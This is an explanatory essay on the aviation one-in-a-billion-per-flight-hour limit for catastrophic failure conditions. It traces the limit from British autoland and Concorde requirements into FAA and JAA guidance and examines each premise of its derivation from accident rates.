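# The one-in-a-billion-per-flight-hour target for catastrophic failures in aviation: its origin, why it was never tested, and what it implies for AI

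## What the one-in-a-billion figure applies to

Before an airline can carry passengers in a new type of airliner, the manufacturer must show an aviation regulator that the design is safe, including systems such as electrical supply, hydraulics, flight controls, instruments and computers. For the worst failures of these systems, American and European regulators use a benchmark of one in a billion per flight hour, usually written 10^-9. This figure is an upper limit on the average probability per flight hour of one particular failure condition, which is much narrower than the chance that an airliner will crash.

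The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft in the United States, defines "failure condition" in its current advisory circular on the subject, *System Design and Analysis* (AC 25.1309-1B, 2024). It is a condition that affects the aircraft, its occupants or other people, and that is caused or contributed to by one or more failures or errors. A failure happens to a component, as when a pump stops or a sensor sends a wrong reading. The failure condition is the resulting state of the aircraft, and engineers take the phase of flight, the weather and outside events into account when they judge it.

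### Loss of electrical power, counted four ways

Loss of all electrical power in flight is a failure condition whose severity depends on the aircraft's design. In its *Special Conditions* (2008) for the Boeing 787-8, a set of requirements for that model alone, the FAA noted that mechanical flight controls had let crews keep flying while they looked for the fault and restarted engines. Newer designs often lack mechanical controls. The FAA's *Special Conditions* (2024) for the Gulfstream G700 and G800 concern electronic flight controls that depend on the aircraft's electrical generation and distribution. Without a backup supply, the crew would lose control of the aircraft in a power failure that the crew of an older design could have survived.

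Four different quantities attach to this example, and only one of them has a limit of 10^-9.

Start with the failure rate of a part. Generators, relays and sensors fail far more often than once in a billion hours, and nobody expects otherwise. The FAA gives a worked case in which a catastrophic failure condition needs two failures, one of them latent, meaning that nothing reveals it when it happens. Suppose the chance that the latent failure is already present is 1 in 1,000. The other part may then fail about once in a million flight hours:

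1/1,000 × 10^-6 per flight hour = 10^-9 per flight hour

If that other part is less reliable, failing once in 100,000 hours, the manufacturer must limit the probability of the latent failure to 1 in 10,000, and the product is still one in a billion. So a part in an acceptable design can fail ten thousand times as often as the failure condition it contributes to.

The one-in-a-billion figure limits the probability of the failure condition itself, which is the product on the right-hand side. In the electrical example, this is the chance per flight hour of losing every source of power at once, through any combination of failures.

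Loss of power is only one way an aircraft's systems could destroy it. The British regulators who devised the figure allowed a combined risk of 10^-7 per flight hour from all catastrophic failure conditions across all systems. They assumed there were one hundred such conditions and divided the risk equally among them, which gave 10^-9 for each.

The accident rate is higher still, because it includes crashes unrelated to system failures. The same regulators started from an assumption of about one serious accident from all causes per million flight hours. On that assumption, reading 10^-9 as the chance of a crash per flight hour understates the risk by a factor of a thousand. The FAA warns against this reading, saying that its probability values "do not represent FAA accident-rate goals or expectations".

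The figure does not cover many of the things that can kill people in an aircraft. Other FAA rules cover structural strength, stall behaviour, jammed control surfaces and engine rotors that burst through their casings. The FAA also exempts emergency exits and emergency lighting, because evacuations vary too much for it to define scenarios in which to calculate a probability. Sabotage does not count as an external event. Pilots are not assigned a failure rate, because the FAA does not consider it feasible to quantify crew error. Engineers instead check whether a crew would recognise the warning and could act on it without an excessive workload. If so, the analysis assumes that the crew acts successfully. A calculated 10^-9 may depend on this generous assumption.

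### Severity classes and their probability bands

The more harm a failure condition would do, the less likely it has to be. Manufacturers sort every failure condition into one of five classes, and the FAA sets a permitted probability for each class, in words and as a number.

| Class | Effect | Permitted probability | Average probability per flight hour, on the order of |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience at most | No requirement | No requirement |
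| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, slightly more work for the crew, some discomfort | Probable | 10^-3 or less |
| Major | Significantly smaller margins or more workload; physical distress, possibly injuries | Remote | 10^-5 or less |
| Hazardous | Large loss of margins; a crew too burdened to be reliable; or serious or fatal injuries to a relatively small number of people other than the flight crew | Extremely remote | 10^-7 or less |
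| Catastrophic | Multiple fatalities, usually with the loss of the aircraft | Extremely improbable | 10^-9 or less |

In the table, the more severe the effect of a failure condition, the less probable the condition must be. From major upwards, each step in severity cuts the permitted probability by a factor of a hundred. For minor conditions the number is only a reference, and manufacturers need not calculate anything.

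The verbal terms also have definitions based on the lives of aircraft and fleets. A remote failure condition is not expected on each aircraft, but may occur several times across a number of them. An extremely remote one may occur a few times in the life of the whole fleet of that type, and an extremely improbable one should never occur in that time.

If 1,000 aircraft of one type each fly 50,000 hours, the fleet accumulates 50 million flight hours. A failure condition with a probability of 10^-5 per flight hour would then occur about 500 times, or once for every two aircraft. At 10^-7 it would occur about five times in the whole fleet. At 10^-9 the expected number is 0.05, or roughly a one-in-twenty chance that it ever happens, which fits the description "not anticipated to occur." But if the type had a hundred catastrophic failure conditions, each exactly at the 10^-9 limit, the fleet could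 expect five catastrophes, and the description would not fit the hundred conditions taken together.

The bands are also approximate. The FAA writes "on the order of" because data on component failures are seldom precise enough for accurate estimates. For the two rarest bands, it may accept a calculated probability up to three times the limit, so 3 × 10^-9 can pass as extremely improbable. It may allow a larger factor case by case.

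Engineers also use judgement earlier, when they choose the severity class, and their choice can change the permitted probability by a factor of a hundred. The FAA counts two or more deaths as "multiple fatalities", and it normally treats any failure condition that would prevent continued safe flight and landing as catastrophic. The boundary with the hazardous class is unclear because that class allows deaths among "a relatively small number" of people. During the rulemaking that led to the FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), the Canadian regulator argued that any death should make a condition catastrophic. The FAA declined, citing long-standing practice and agreement with Europe. It had also proposed defining a "small number" of fatal injuries as one, but dropped that after manufacturers objected. Applicants have applied the phrase differently according to the size of the aircraft and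 the fleet, and the FAA will continue to accept this.

### A regulation in words, a number in guidance

The one-in-a-billion figure does not appear in the binding American rule for large airliners, section 25.1309 of Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations (14 CFR 25.1309). Under the FAA's August 2024 rewrite, each catastrophic failure condition "must be extremely improbable" and "must not result from a single failure". A companion section defines "extremely improbable" by the life of the fleet, also without a figure. For smaller aeroplanes, the binding text of 14 CFR 23.2510 includes the inverse rule, but it also gives the probabilities in words.

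The paragraph of 25.1309 that limits failure conditions contains only one number, 1/1,000. It applies to latent failures, where two failures together would be catastrophic and either could stay hidden for more than one flight. The FAA had also wanted the rule to set a limit of 1/1,000 for every latent failure that could contribute to a hazardous or catastrophic condition. Garmin, an aircraft electronics maker, objected that this limit would apply no matter how many further failures had to coincide before anyone was in danger. The FAA agreed and moved the limit to the advisory circular, as one acceptable method among others.

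The 10^-9 figure also appears in the circular, which does not have the force of law. Manufacturers may propose other methods, and the FAA commits to considering them. A design within the circular's probability bands provides "some, but not necessarily sufficient, evidence" of compliance. If experience indicates that a failure condition can occur, a calculated probability below 10^-9 is not enough to classify it as extremely improbable. In 2008, for example, the FAA observed that aircraft in service had lost all power from the generators on their engines and auxiliary power unit (a small extra turbine). It concluded that such a loss was "not extremely improbable", and Boeing had to design the 787 to operate without power from those generators.

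In practice, few manufacturers of complex aircraft can ignore the one-in-a-billion figure. The FAA expects a detailed analysis of every hazardous and catastrophic failure condition, usually with a numerical part. It makes exceptions only for simple, conventional installations and for designs very similar to ones that have already complied.

The figure began in Britain, where the Air Registration Board oversaw airworthiness until the Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) took over its work in the 1970s. The FAA's historical note credits the CAA even for the 1960s, before that handover. The FAA later adopted the figure in American guidance. In Europe, the national authorities worked together as the Joint Aviation Authorities (JAA), whose rule *JAR 25.1309* also used the words "extremely improbable" for any failure condition that would prevent continued safe flight and landing. The JAA's successor,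 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), follows the American approach. It states the requirement in words in its certification specification and gives the number 10^-9 in an accompanying text on acceptable means of compliance, which it describes as not mandatory.

### The fail-safe rule

A design could meet the one-in-a-billion target and still fail certification, because no single failure may be catastrophic, however improbable it is. Under the fail-safe design concept, engineers must assume that any single element, component or connection will fail during any one flight, even if its proven failure rate is 10^-12 per hour. They usually meet this requirement through redundancy, which means providing a second, independent means of doing the same job, and by separating the two so that the failure of one does not disable the other.

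When the FAA drafted a related rule on the loads that failing systems put on the structure, Airbus, Bombardier and the Canadian regulator asked it to exclude single failures that an applicant had shown to be extremely improbable. The FAA refused. It wrote that it has long held that single failures cannot be accepted as extremely improbable, and that excluding them would reduce safety.

The FAA allows narrow exceptions. Engineers may set aside a failure if any knowledgeable, experienced person would conclude that it would not occur, but they may not use probabilistic methods to reach that conclusion. The FAA may also accept a single failure that is dangerous only in operating or environmental conditions that are extremely remote.

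A "single failure" here can be more than one broken part. It includes any set of failures that the manufacturer cannot show to be independent of one another. On 7 January 2008, a Boeing 747-400 with 365 people aboard had a substantial water leak in its forward galley while descending towards Bangkok. ATSB (2008), the Australian transport safety investigator, reported that over the next 12 to 13 minutes cockpit indications showed three of the aircraft's alternating-current buses, the main distribution points for electrical power, without supply. The ATSB found that overflowing drain water had entered the generator control units. The event proved less serious than first reports had suggested. Even so, multiplying the failure rates of the separate generator channels would have given a misleadingly small probability of losing several together, because one leak reached several channels.

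The fail-safe rule therefore guards against a weakness in the calculation. Multiplying small probabilities is valid only if the failures are independent, and engineers have to show by other means that the design makes them so.

One aircraft would have to fly nonstop for about 114,000 years to accumulate a billion flight hours. Where did regulators get this number, and how good were the premises behind it? How can a manufacturer show that a design meets it before the first passenger boards? Could anyone set a similar figure for AI systems, and know whether a system met it?

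## How the figure entered British, American and European guidance

British regulators set a numerical safety requirement for automatic landing, then for Concorde, then for airliners in general. The FAA adopted the British values in 1982 and credits the British with the one-in-a-billion figure. Many people credit the FAA because engineers usually encounter the figure in an FAA circular.

*Bounding the Black Box* (2026), a proposal for certifying AI systems statistically, makes a different error by tracing the figure to DO-178, the aviation industry's standard for developing software. DO-178 governs how developers write and check airborne software. In *Aircraft System Safety*, a doctoral thesis on how aircraft systems perform in service, Bond (2006) points out that the standard has no method for estimating the probability of a software failure.

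### Statistics before systems

Regulators have always had to judge how likely a failure is. They required biplanes to have duplicate flight control cables because they thought a single cable was too likely to fail and a second one was practicable. This example comes from a 2002 draft rule. The rule came out of the FAA's *System Design and Analysis Harmonization and Technology Update* (1996), a project in which an advisory committee worked on aligning American and European requirements.

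Tait (1994), in *Reliability, safety and civil aviation*, dates the modern discipline from the point at which engineers began to make predictions from statistical information. British researchers had already gathered some of this information, reporting on the structure of wind in 1909 and measuring the accelerations of aeroplanes in flight in 1918. In May 1939 A. G. Pugsley and R. A. Fairthorne wrote a *Note on Airworthiness Statistics* for the Aeronautical Research Council, and in September 1942 Pugsley published *A Philosophy of Aeroplane Strength Factors*. A strength factor is the margin by which a structure's strength must exceed the load engineers expect it to carry. Choosing one is partly a statistical problem, since gusts vary and so does the strength of wings built to the same drawing.

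In 1963 B. K. O. Lundberg, of the Aeronautical Research Institute of Sweden, devoted the second part of his report *Speed and Safety in Civil Aviation* to safety. However, neither the FAA nor Bond traces the 10^-9 figure to Lundberg or Pugsley. Their histories begin with aircraft systems, and the first system to need a numerical safety target was one for landing automatically in fog.

### Automatic landing

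Britain formed its Blind Landing Experimental Unit in 1945 and 1946. A former member recalls in *The development of Automatic Landing* that the unit's remit covered air force, naval and civil aircraft. A pilot who sees an autopilot malfunction in clear weather can take over, but in fog just above the runway the pilot may not have enough visibility or time, so an equipment failure can immediately cause an accident.

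The unit's early system had a single channel. That was acceptable in military aircraft but would not have been acceptable in airliners, according to Mentour Pilot's *Blind Faith*, a history of the technology. An airliner needed extra channels to take over if one failed.

In its 2002 draft, the FAA explained why regulators could no longer simply ask for two or three of everything. Each additional independent channel makes a total failure less likely, and in theory a designer can keep adding them indefinitely. But each also adds cost, complexity and the risk of unforeseen failure conditions. To know when to stop, the designer needs to know what probability of total failure the regulator will accept.

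Bond reports that the British companies working on automatic landing put this question to the Air Registration Board in the late 1950s. In November 1961 the Board issued Paper 367, *Airworthiness Requirements for Auto-flare and Automatic Landing*. When Elliott Brothers applied the Board's requirement to the VC10 airliner, the risk of a fatal accident during an automatic landing had to be less than one in ten million. Paper 367 is the most likely source of that number.

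This is a risk of 10^-7 per landing, not per flight hour. If an aircraft lands automatically once every two flight hours, that equals 5 × 10^-8 per flight hour. The requirement also covered only one function, used for a short part of each flight, whereas the later figure of 10^-7 per flight hour covered every system on the aircraft.

Airlines moved slowly. In 1963 The Spectator's *Fog Landings for Airliners* reported no known serious accident in hundreds of thousands of experimental fog landings, and criticised operators for still not committing themselves. The Board cleared the technology in stages. On 3 June 1965 it approved a two-channel Smiths system for "autoflare" landings in the Hawker Siddeley Trident, in which the system controls the aircraft's pitch down to the runway while the pilot keeps it lined up. A week later eighty passengers on a British European Airways flight to Heathrow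 became the first to land this way in scheduled service, as the trade column *Ear‐to‐ground* (1965) recorded.

The Board kept its landing criteria out of its main rulebook, the British Civil Airworthiness Requirements. In the late 1960s, Mayes explained in *Autolanding and Safety* that the criteria still existed only as technical notes and working drafts, because the Board was reluctant to devise arbitrary rules for such a new operation. A numerical target suits a regulator in that position because it limits the risk and leaves the choice of design to the manufacturer.

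### Concorde and the British requirements

Concorde raised the same difficulty for a whole aircraft. According to Bond, its manufacturers, the British Aircraft Corporation and France's Aerospatiale, recognised early that such an advanced design needed much more detailed analysis than earlier airliners had received. They borrowed NASA's method of listing the ways parts could fail and the effects of each failure. NASA had not estimated how probable the failures were, so the manufacturers worked with the Air Registration Board to develop requirements for doing so.

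The result was a set of rules for Concorde alone, the TSS Standards, named after the French for "supersonic transport". Tait dates Standard 1-1, on airworthiness objectives and system analysis, to July 1969. Concorde had first flown that March.

The historical appendix to the FAA's 2024 circular gives the fullest official description of the Concorde standard. The British regulators derived their combined limit of 10^-7 per flight hour from the overall accident rate and a rough estimate that systems caused 10 per cent of severe accidents. The standard had four classes of severity, from minor to catastrophic, and assigned a numerical probability to each class except the catastrophic one. The FAA attributes the omission to the fail-safe rule against catastrophic single failures. Catastrophic failure conditions therefore had a combined limit but no individual limits.

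A collective limit is awkward to apply because nobody can tell whether a design meets it until engineers have analysed every system on the aircraft numerically and added up the results. A team designing the hydraulics would not know how much risk it could use, because that would depend on the electrical system, the flight controls and everything else. The FAA writes that the British regulators came to see this whole-aircraft analysis as onerous and somewhat impractical while certifying Concorde. Once they had divided the total among an assumed one hundred conditions, each team could work to its own limit.

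The FAA attributes this apportionment to the British Civil Airworthiness Requirements, which it says otherwise applied the Concorde rules to airliners in general. The FAA gives no date for it. Tait cites Issue 10 of Section D, the part on aeroplanes, from November 1971. He also lists Board Paper 484, *Proposed Method for Assessment of Airworthiness of Systems*, from January 1969, six months before TSS Standard 1-1. The Board may therefore have been drafting a general method and the Concorde rules at the same time, rather than copying the general method from the Concorde rules as the FAA's account implies.

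Bond records that the people who first worked with these numbers, in the British Aircraft Corporation's reliability, safety and maintainability group, found that they risked becoming "probability happy". They had concentrated on failure probabilities almost to the exclusion of engineering judgement, and juggling the figures to meet a target could hide more basic questions about how the systems behaved.

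### The American circulars

American regulators had for years evaluated systems against what they called the single-fault criterion. The name was misleading, as the FAA acknowledged in *System Design Analysis* (1982), because manufacturers also had to consider hidden faults and faults that followed from other faults. In 1970 the FAA amended the rule to require them to consider multiple faults as well, and introduced probabilistic wording. A failure condition that would prevent continued safe flight and landing had to be "extremely improbable", and a less serious one "improbable". The rule gave no numbers for either term.

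The FAA then encountered a British-style safety analysis through Concorde. In January 1979 it issued a data sheet for the aircraft's American type certificate. The data sheet, which Bond quotes, required anyone who modified a system subject to special maintenance requirements to evaluate the system's reliability in a way consistent with "the Concorde's certification safety analyses".

The FAA published its first numbers for the two terms on 7 September 1982, in circular AC 25.1309-1. It defined an extremely improbable event as one with a probability on the order of 10^-9 or less, normally per hour of flight. The FAA called its ranges "goals" and let them overlap because probability estimates are inexact. For a function used only during part of a flight, such as landing, the manufacturer was to calculate the risk for that period instead. The circular also gave a rule of thumb that the simultaneous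 failure of two reliable, independent systems, each with dual redundancy, should generally be extremely improbable.

The 1982 circular does not show how the 10^-9 figure was derived. Its background section justifies numerical analysis by citing the growing complexity and criticality of aircraft systems, but gives no accident rate, total permitted risk or count of failure conditions. Someone who read only this document could easily have concluded that the FAA had chosen the number itself.

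The FAA also simplified the British scheme by sorting functions into non-essential, essential and critical groups. The essential group covered two British classes, major and hazardous, so the American guidance had no limit between 10^-5 and 10^-9.

Two petitions followed in 1986. Everett Morris asked the FAA to define its probability terms in the regulations and proposed defining "extremely improbable" by the life of the fleet, as the rule does now. The Aerospace Industries of America wanted the rule to make qualitative analysis the norm, with numerical analysis added only where appropriate and necessary. In the 2002 draft, the FAA agreed with Morris that the terms needed better definitions. It responded to the industry's request by proposing to move the description of the analysis from the rule to guidance.

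The FAA's second circular, AC 25.1309-1A of June 1988, kept the 10^-9 figure but changed the definition of "extremely improbable". In 1982 the FAA had described such events as so unlikely that engineers need not assume they would ever occur, unless their judgement required it. The 1988 definition refers to the entire operational life of all aeroplanes of one type, much as Morris had suggested. The circular explains the origin of the numbers only in general terms, stating that the criteria were based on historical data about accidents and hazardous incidents to which failures had contributed, and had become commonly accepted. It gives no derivation either, and does not mention one hundred failure conditions.

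### The derivation in print

In Europe, the joint requirements for large aeroplanes, JAR-25, came with numbers before they came with a full explanation. Tait cites a December 1976 version of JAR-25, and Bond reports that companion documents called Advisory Circulars Joint listed the probabilities regulators expected for each class of hazard.

The Joint Aviation Authorities (JAA) set out the reasoning in AMJ 25.1309, the advisory text to their rule, dated 11 May 1990. They modelled it on the American circular of 1988 and underlined the passages that differed. Unlike the circular, AMJ 25.1309 gives the whole derivation, from the accident rate to the limit for each failure condition.

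The JAA wrote that it is "assumed, arbitrarily" that an aeroplane has about one hundred failure conditions that would prevent continued safe flight and landing. Its reason, which the FAA also gave later, was that nobody could check the total without analysing all the systems together. The JAA explained how the figure was calculated but did not mention Concorde or the British requirements at this point in the text, so a reader would not learn there who had calculated it.

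The alignment project of 1996 brought the derivation to the United States. Its working group drafted a joint American and European circular. The version dated 10 June 2002, known as the "Arsenal" draft after a word on its cover, repeats the JAA's explanation almost word for word, including "arbitrarily". It also applies the limit to the *average* probability per flight hour, which it defines over the operating life of all aeroplanes of the type.

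In the draft rule that went with it, the FAA gave a longer history of the figure. It named the British Civil Airworthiness Requirements as the first to set acceptable numerical probabilities for the systems of large airliners. It called the assumption of one hundred "somewhat arbitrary" and said the British had "apparently" made two more assumptions, including that engineers could foresee every failure condition that mattered. It also admitted that the numbers had caused "misinterpretation, confusion, and controversy" ever since the FAA adopted them.

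The committee sent the package to the FAA in August 2002, but the FAA did not publish a proposed rule until December 2022. The FAA observed that aircraft systems were by then much more integrated than in 1970, when it established its safety criteria, and that gaps between the requirements for different systems could leave hazards unaddressed. It issued the final rule in August 2024, together with AC 25.1309-1B, the third circular in the series.

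The 2024 rule and circular gave American guidance a separate hazardous class with a limit of 10^-7, which British regulators had used decades earlier. The limit for catastrophic failures stayed at 10^-9. AC 25.1309-1B is the first of the three circulars to contain the derivation, 42 years after the FAA adopted the result. The FAA dropped the word "arbitrarily" and refers instead to a "theoretical" one hundred conditions.

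### Where the accounts conflict

Bond and the FAA agree that the figure is British, and disagree about how the British arrived at it.

Bond traces the figure to automatic landing. In his account, the Board's statistics on landing accidents showed about one accident per million flying hours from all causes and one per ten million from system failures, so the Board required new systems to do better than 10^-7. Concorde's designers then assumed, early in the design, that about one hundred failure conditions were potentially catastrophic, and set a target of 10^-9 for each.

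The FAA's 2024 history begins with Concorde and omits automatic landing. According to this account, the division by one hundred came later, during certification, and the resulting number went into the general British requirements.

The documents support only part of Bond's claim about automatic landing. The Board had a numerical requirement for it years before the Concorde standard, and in 2002 the FAA cited regulators' autoland criteria as an example of how quantitative methods gained acceptance in the 1960s. But that requirement was 10^-7 per landing, whereas the JAA and FAA derivations start from the rate of serious accidents of all kinds per flight hour. Bond moves from statistics on landings to a rate per flying hour without explaining the change of unit. Automatic landing was probably the first system the Board regulated by a probability, and it perhaps made 10^-7 a familiar number,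 but there is no sign that 10^-9 came from it.

The step from 10^-7 to 10^-9 divided the permitted risk among failure conditions without reducing the total. One hundred failure conditions at 10^-9 each add up to 10^-7, the rate Bond gives for existing aircraft, so the step was not the hundredfold improvement in safety that he calls it.

The two accounts differ less than they seem to about when the assumption of one hundred catastrophic failure conditions was made, since both connect it with Concorde. But if it dates from the early design stages, it is odd that a standard issued in July 1969, after Concorde's first flight, set no limit for individual catastrophic failure conditions. The manufacturers may have used 10^-9 as a private design aim before any regulator wrote it down, which would fit Bond's description of it as a design aim.

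The FAA's appendix is also inconsistent. Its first paragraph states that the Concorde standard had no individual number for catastrophic failure conditions. It later says that the probability values in the FAA's 1988 circular were the same as those in the British requirements "and Concorde standard", and that today's values are unchanged from those "derived for the Concorde program". These statements can be reconciled only by reading them loosely, to mean that the regulators worked out 10^-9 during the Concorde programme and recorded it in the general requirements.

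Neither account is first-hand, and neither quotes the British texts. The FAA was writing half a century later about another country's regulator, and it credits the Civil Aviation Authority with decisions made before that body existed. Bond gets at least one date wrong. He writes that the FAA first issued Part 25, its standards for large airliners, in 1974, but the FAA had already amended them in 1970.

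On balance, the evidence favors the FAA's account that 10^-9 entered official guidance through the British Civil Airworthiness Requirements. The FAA's histories of 2002 and 2024 agree on this, and the later one specifies what the Concorde standard left out. It is still uncertain when someone first divided by one hundred. Paper 484 could settle this, because if the assumption behind this division appears there, the Board had made it by January 1969, before the Concorde standard came out.

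The accounts use the same inputs. Neither the JAA nor the FAA cites accident data for the accident rate or for the share of accidents due to systems, and both present the figure of one hundred failure conditions as an assumption.

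## The derivation from accident rates, premise by premise

As numbered steps, the JAA's argument reads:

1. Serious accidents from operational and airframe-related causes happen about once per million flight hours, or 10^-6 per hour.
2. The aircraft's systems cause about 10 per cent of them.
3. New designs should do no worse, so all systems together may cause at most one serious accident per ten million flight hours, or 10^-7 per hour.
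4. An aeroplane has about one hundred failure conditions that would prevent continued safe flight and landing.
5. Each of these conditions gets an equal share of the permitted risk.
6. Each condition may therefore have a probability of at most 10^-9 per flight hour.

In one line:

accident rate × share caused by systems ÷ number of conditions = 10^-6 × 0.1 ÷ 100 = 10^-9 per flight hour

Investigators can check the accident rate and the 10 per cent share against accident records, and engineers could count the failure conditions on a real aircraft. The requirement that new designs do no worse is a policy choice, and giving each failure condition an equal share of the risk is a convenience.

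### One serious accident per million flight hours

The JAA did not define a serious accident, which matters because most accidents kill nobody. Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026), which covers large Western-built jets, lists 645 fatal accidents in 1,969 million flight hours since 1959, or 0.33 per million hours. Adding the non-fatal accidents, most of which involved substantial damage or the loss of the aircraft, raises the count to 2,219, or 1.13 per million. As an average over the whole period, the JAA's rate is three times too high if "serious" means fatal and about right if it includes all accidents.

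An average over 67 years is a poor guide to the accident rate when the British regulators made their calculation. Bond gives fatal accident rates from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency. In the JAA's unit, they were 1.7 per million flight hours in 1975, 1.3 in 1985, 0.8 in 1995 and 0.7 in 2002. He also gives 3.15 for 2003, which is hard to believe because he elsewhere names 2003 as a year of progress in reducing the accident rate.

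Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2026) sorts jets into four generations and gives ten-year average fatal accident rates per flight. For the earliest generation, which includes the Comet, the Boeing 707 and the VC10, the series ends around 1981 at 2.45 fatal accidents per million flights. If those flights averaged 1.5 to 2 hours, the rate was 1.2 to 1.6 per million flight hours, close to ICAO's figures for the same years.

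So one per million was a fair estimate for fatal accidents by the time the JAA published it. It was probably too low for the 1960s, when the British regulators adopted it. Airbus says accident rates peaked in that decade, and Boeing says fatal accident rates improved dramatically over the first ten years of jet travel.

Vincent (2021), in *Understanding ‘one in a billion’ in aircraft system safety assessments*, starts from a much higher rate: roughly four accidents from all causes per million hours worldwide in the 1970s. He gives no source and does not say which accidents he includes. His figure may still be compatible with ICAO's. Boeing's records contain more than three accidents of all kinds for every fatal one, so a fatal rate of 1.7 could easily accompany a total of four or more.

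Flying has become much safer since then. The International Air Transport Association, the airlines' trade body, reports one fatal accident per 5.6 million flights for 2021 to 2025, counting both jets and turboprops (IATA 2026). At two hours a flight, that is about 0.09 per million flight hours. Boeing lists three fatal accidents in 78.3 million jet flight hours in 2025, or 0.04 per million. Boeing's count excludes the Air India crash of that June, whose cause was still undetermined when it published; including the crash raises the rate to 0.05. One year's figures are unstable, but both sources put the current rate at a tenth of the JAA's baseline or less. Airbus also finds that the rate has fallen from one generation of aircraft to the next, from 1.11 fatal accidents per million flights for the second to 0.14 for the third and 0.04 for the fourth, the fly-by-wire aircraft that entered service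 from 1988.

Flight hours are a debatable unit. Boeing calculates its rates per departure, because accidents correlate more strongly with departures than with hours. Landing takes about 1 per cent of a typical 90-minute flight but accounted for 35 per cent of recent fatal accidents, while cruise takes 57 per cent of the time and accounted for 10 per cent. Vincent prefers hours, on the ground that time of exposure relates best to people's lives. *Normalized Average Probability*, an unsigned technical article on MathPages, also defends hours, arguing that because large jets all cruise at about the same speed, risk per hour is proportional to risk per mile travelled.

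Measuring risk per hour instead of per flight affects the trend as well as the level. Boeing's totals imply an average flight of 2.0 hours since 1959 and 2.4 hours in 2025. If the risk per flight had stayed the same, longer flights would have cut the hourly rate by about a sixth.

### A tenth of accidents caused by systems

Later figures for the systems' share range from 5 to 32 per cent, partly because analysts have counted different things.

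Airbus attributes 5 per cent of fatal accidents from 2005 to 2025 to the failure of a system or component, engines included. Boeing's regional tables for 2016 to 2025 list five of 31 fatal accidents, or 16 per cent, in the equivalent categories, and two of the five were engine failures. With so few accidents, the underlying share could plausibly be from 5 to 34 per cent. According to Bond, most safety bodies attribute about 20 per cent of fatal accidents to system failures and the rest to human factors. He also reports that 11 of the 34 fatal accidents in 2005, or 32 per cent, had technical or maintenance factors among their causes. This measure is broader because it includes accidents even if such a factor was not the main cause.

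The line between system failure and crew error is also unclear. If an instrument fails and the crew then loses control, Airbus would classify the accident as loss of control unless the instrument failure was the primary cause. Analysts can disagree about which cause was primary.

The 10 per cent share is probably the soundest number in the argument, and its uncertainty is tolerable for the derivation. A share of 5 per cent would give a limit of 5 × 10^-10 for each condition, and 20 per cent would give 2 × 10^-9. Both are within the factor of three that the FAA accepts.

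The 10 per cent covers accidents caused by systems in any way, including faulty design, but the FAA intends its probability values only for hazards it calls "statistically controllable". In practice, these are failures whose frequency engineers can estimate from data, which they can't do for design flaws. Bond cites a study of 728 accidents between 1985 and 2004, each of which might not have happened without one particular causal factor. Design was that factor in 47 of them, or 6.5 per cent. Some of those flaws may have been outside aircraft systems, but the share is not much smaller than the entire 10 per cent. If the calculable failures on an aircraft add up to 10^-7 per flight hour, they use the whole allowance, and any design flaw pushes the total risk above it.

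### No worse than before

The JAA justified the 10^-7 total in one sentence, saying it "seems reasonable" that systems in new designs should not cause serious accidents more often than systems already did. This requires no improvement in the accident rate, so the number of accidents can grow with traffic. Airbus counts 1.8 million jet flights in 1965 and 35.2 million in 2025. At a constant rate per flight, accidents would have increased almost twentyfold. In 2006 Bond warned that forecast traffic growth could lead to about one major airliner accident a week within a decade unless the rate fell.

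Vincent describes a more demanding standard. On his figures, systems were causing four accidents per ten million hours, and regulators set the objective at one because they thought a safety objective should aim for improvement. Both versions arrive at 10^-7, but the target holds risk steady in the JAA's version and cuts it by three quarters in Vincent's. The JAA's version is better evidence of how regulators reasoned, because the JAA was a regulator explaining its own guidance and Vincent was writing three decades later. Vincent's may better describe the target's effect, because if the true accident rate of the 1960s was above one per million hours, a target meant to preserve existing safety required designers to improve on it.

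### One hundred catastrophic failure conditions

The JAA admitted that it assumed this number of catastrophic failure conditions "arbitrarily". None of the published accounts by the JAA, the FAA, Bond or Vincent cites a count from a real airliner. Manufacturers could supply one, because they must identify every such condition to certify an aircraft, but the FAA acknowledges that they may treat their safety assessments as proprietary.

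The JAA assumed that there were "about" one hundred conditions, whereas the FAA says the British assumed "no more than" one hundred. If one hundred is a maximum, the argument is valid, because a hundred or fewer conditions, each at 10^-9 or less, cannot add up to more than 10^-7. If it is only an estimate, an aircraft with more conditions could exceed that total and still comply with the American rule, which sets no limit on the total.

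The number of failure conditions would depend on how finely the engineers divided them. Vincent writes that there are few catastrophic conditions at the level of the whole aircraft, and gives two examples: unrecoverable loss of control, and the loss or corruption of all cockpit information when the crew needs instruments to fly. Analysts working system by system produce much longer lists. Bond reproduces extracts from an analysis of one electrical system by Goodrich, an equipment supplier, with entries numbered up to at least 47. They range from the loss of a single alternating-current bus, with a limit of 10^-3 per flight hour, to the loss of all four direct-current buses and both batteries, with a limit of 10^-9. Most systems on an airliner would have their own lists, though only some of the entries would be catastrophic.

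The permitted risk also depends on how engineers divide the conditions. Under the FAA's method, all combinations of failures that can cause one condition share a single limit of about 10^-9. Suppose the crew could lose all cockpit information through a fault in the power supply, the display computers or the sensors. If the manufacturer treats this as one condition, the three faults together may have a probability of 10^-9. If it treats them as three conditions, each may reach 10^-9, and the same loss can be three times as probable without breaching any limit.

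The best reply to these objections is that real failure conditions can be less probable than the limit allows. Goodrich calculated a probability of 5.3 × 10^-11 for the loss of all direct-current power, about a nineteenth of what the guidance allows. A thousand such conditions would total about 5 × 10^-8, still within the overall limit of 10^-7. The actual risk depends on the number of conditions multiplied by their average probability, so an underestimate of the number may be offset if the average is far enough below the limit. But one example is weak evidence of how far below the limit the average is across an aircraft.

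The JAA also left some fatal accidents out when it divided up the 10^-7 total. It derived that total from "serious accidents" but allotted all of it to catastrophic conditions. Hazardous conditions, which may kill a small number of people, have their own limit of 10^-7 each. One hazardous condition at its limit is as probable as all one hundred catastrophic conditions combined at theirs. If "serious accidents" include any crash in which someone dies, the guidance permits more of them than the derivation implies.

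### Equal shares

The difficulty of checking a collective total is a reason to give each condition its own limit, but it doesn't explain why the limit should be the same for all of them. Neither the JAA nor the FAA gives a reason for that. The FAA says the British considered a "direct allotment" sufficient for certification.

Unequal shares could achieve the same total at lower cost. Take ten conditions that are hard to make improbable and ninety that are easy. The ten could each have a limit of 5.5 × 10^-9 and the ninety a limit of 5 × 10^-10:

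10 × 5.5 × 10^-9 + 90 × 5 × 10^-10 = 10^-7 per flight hour

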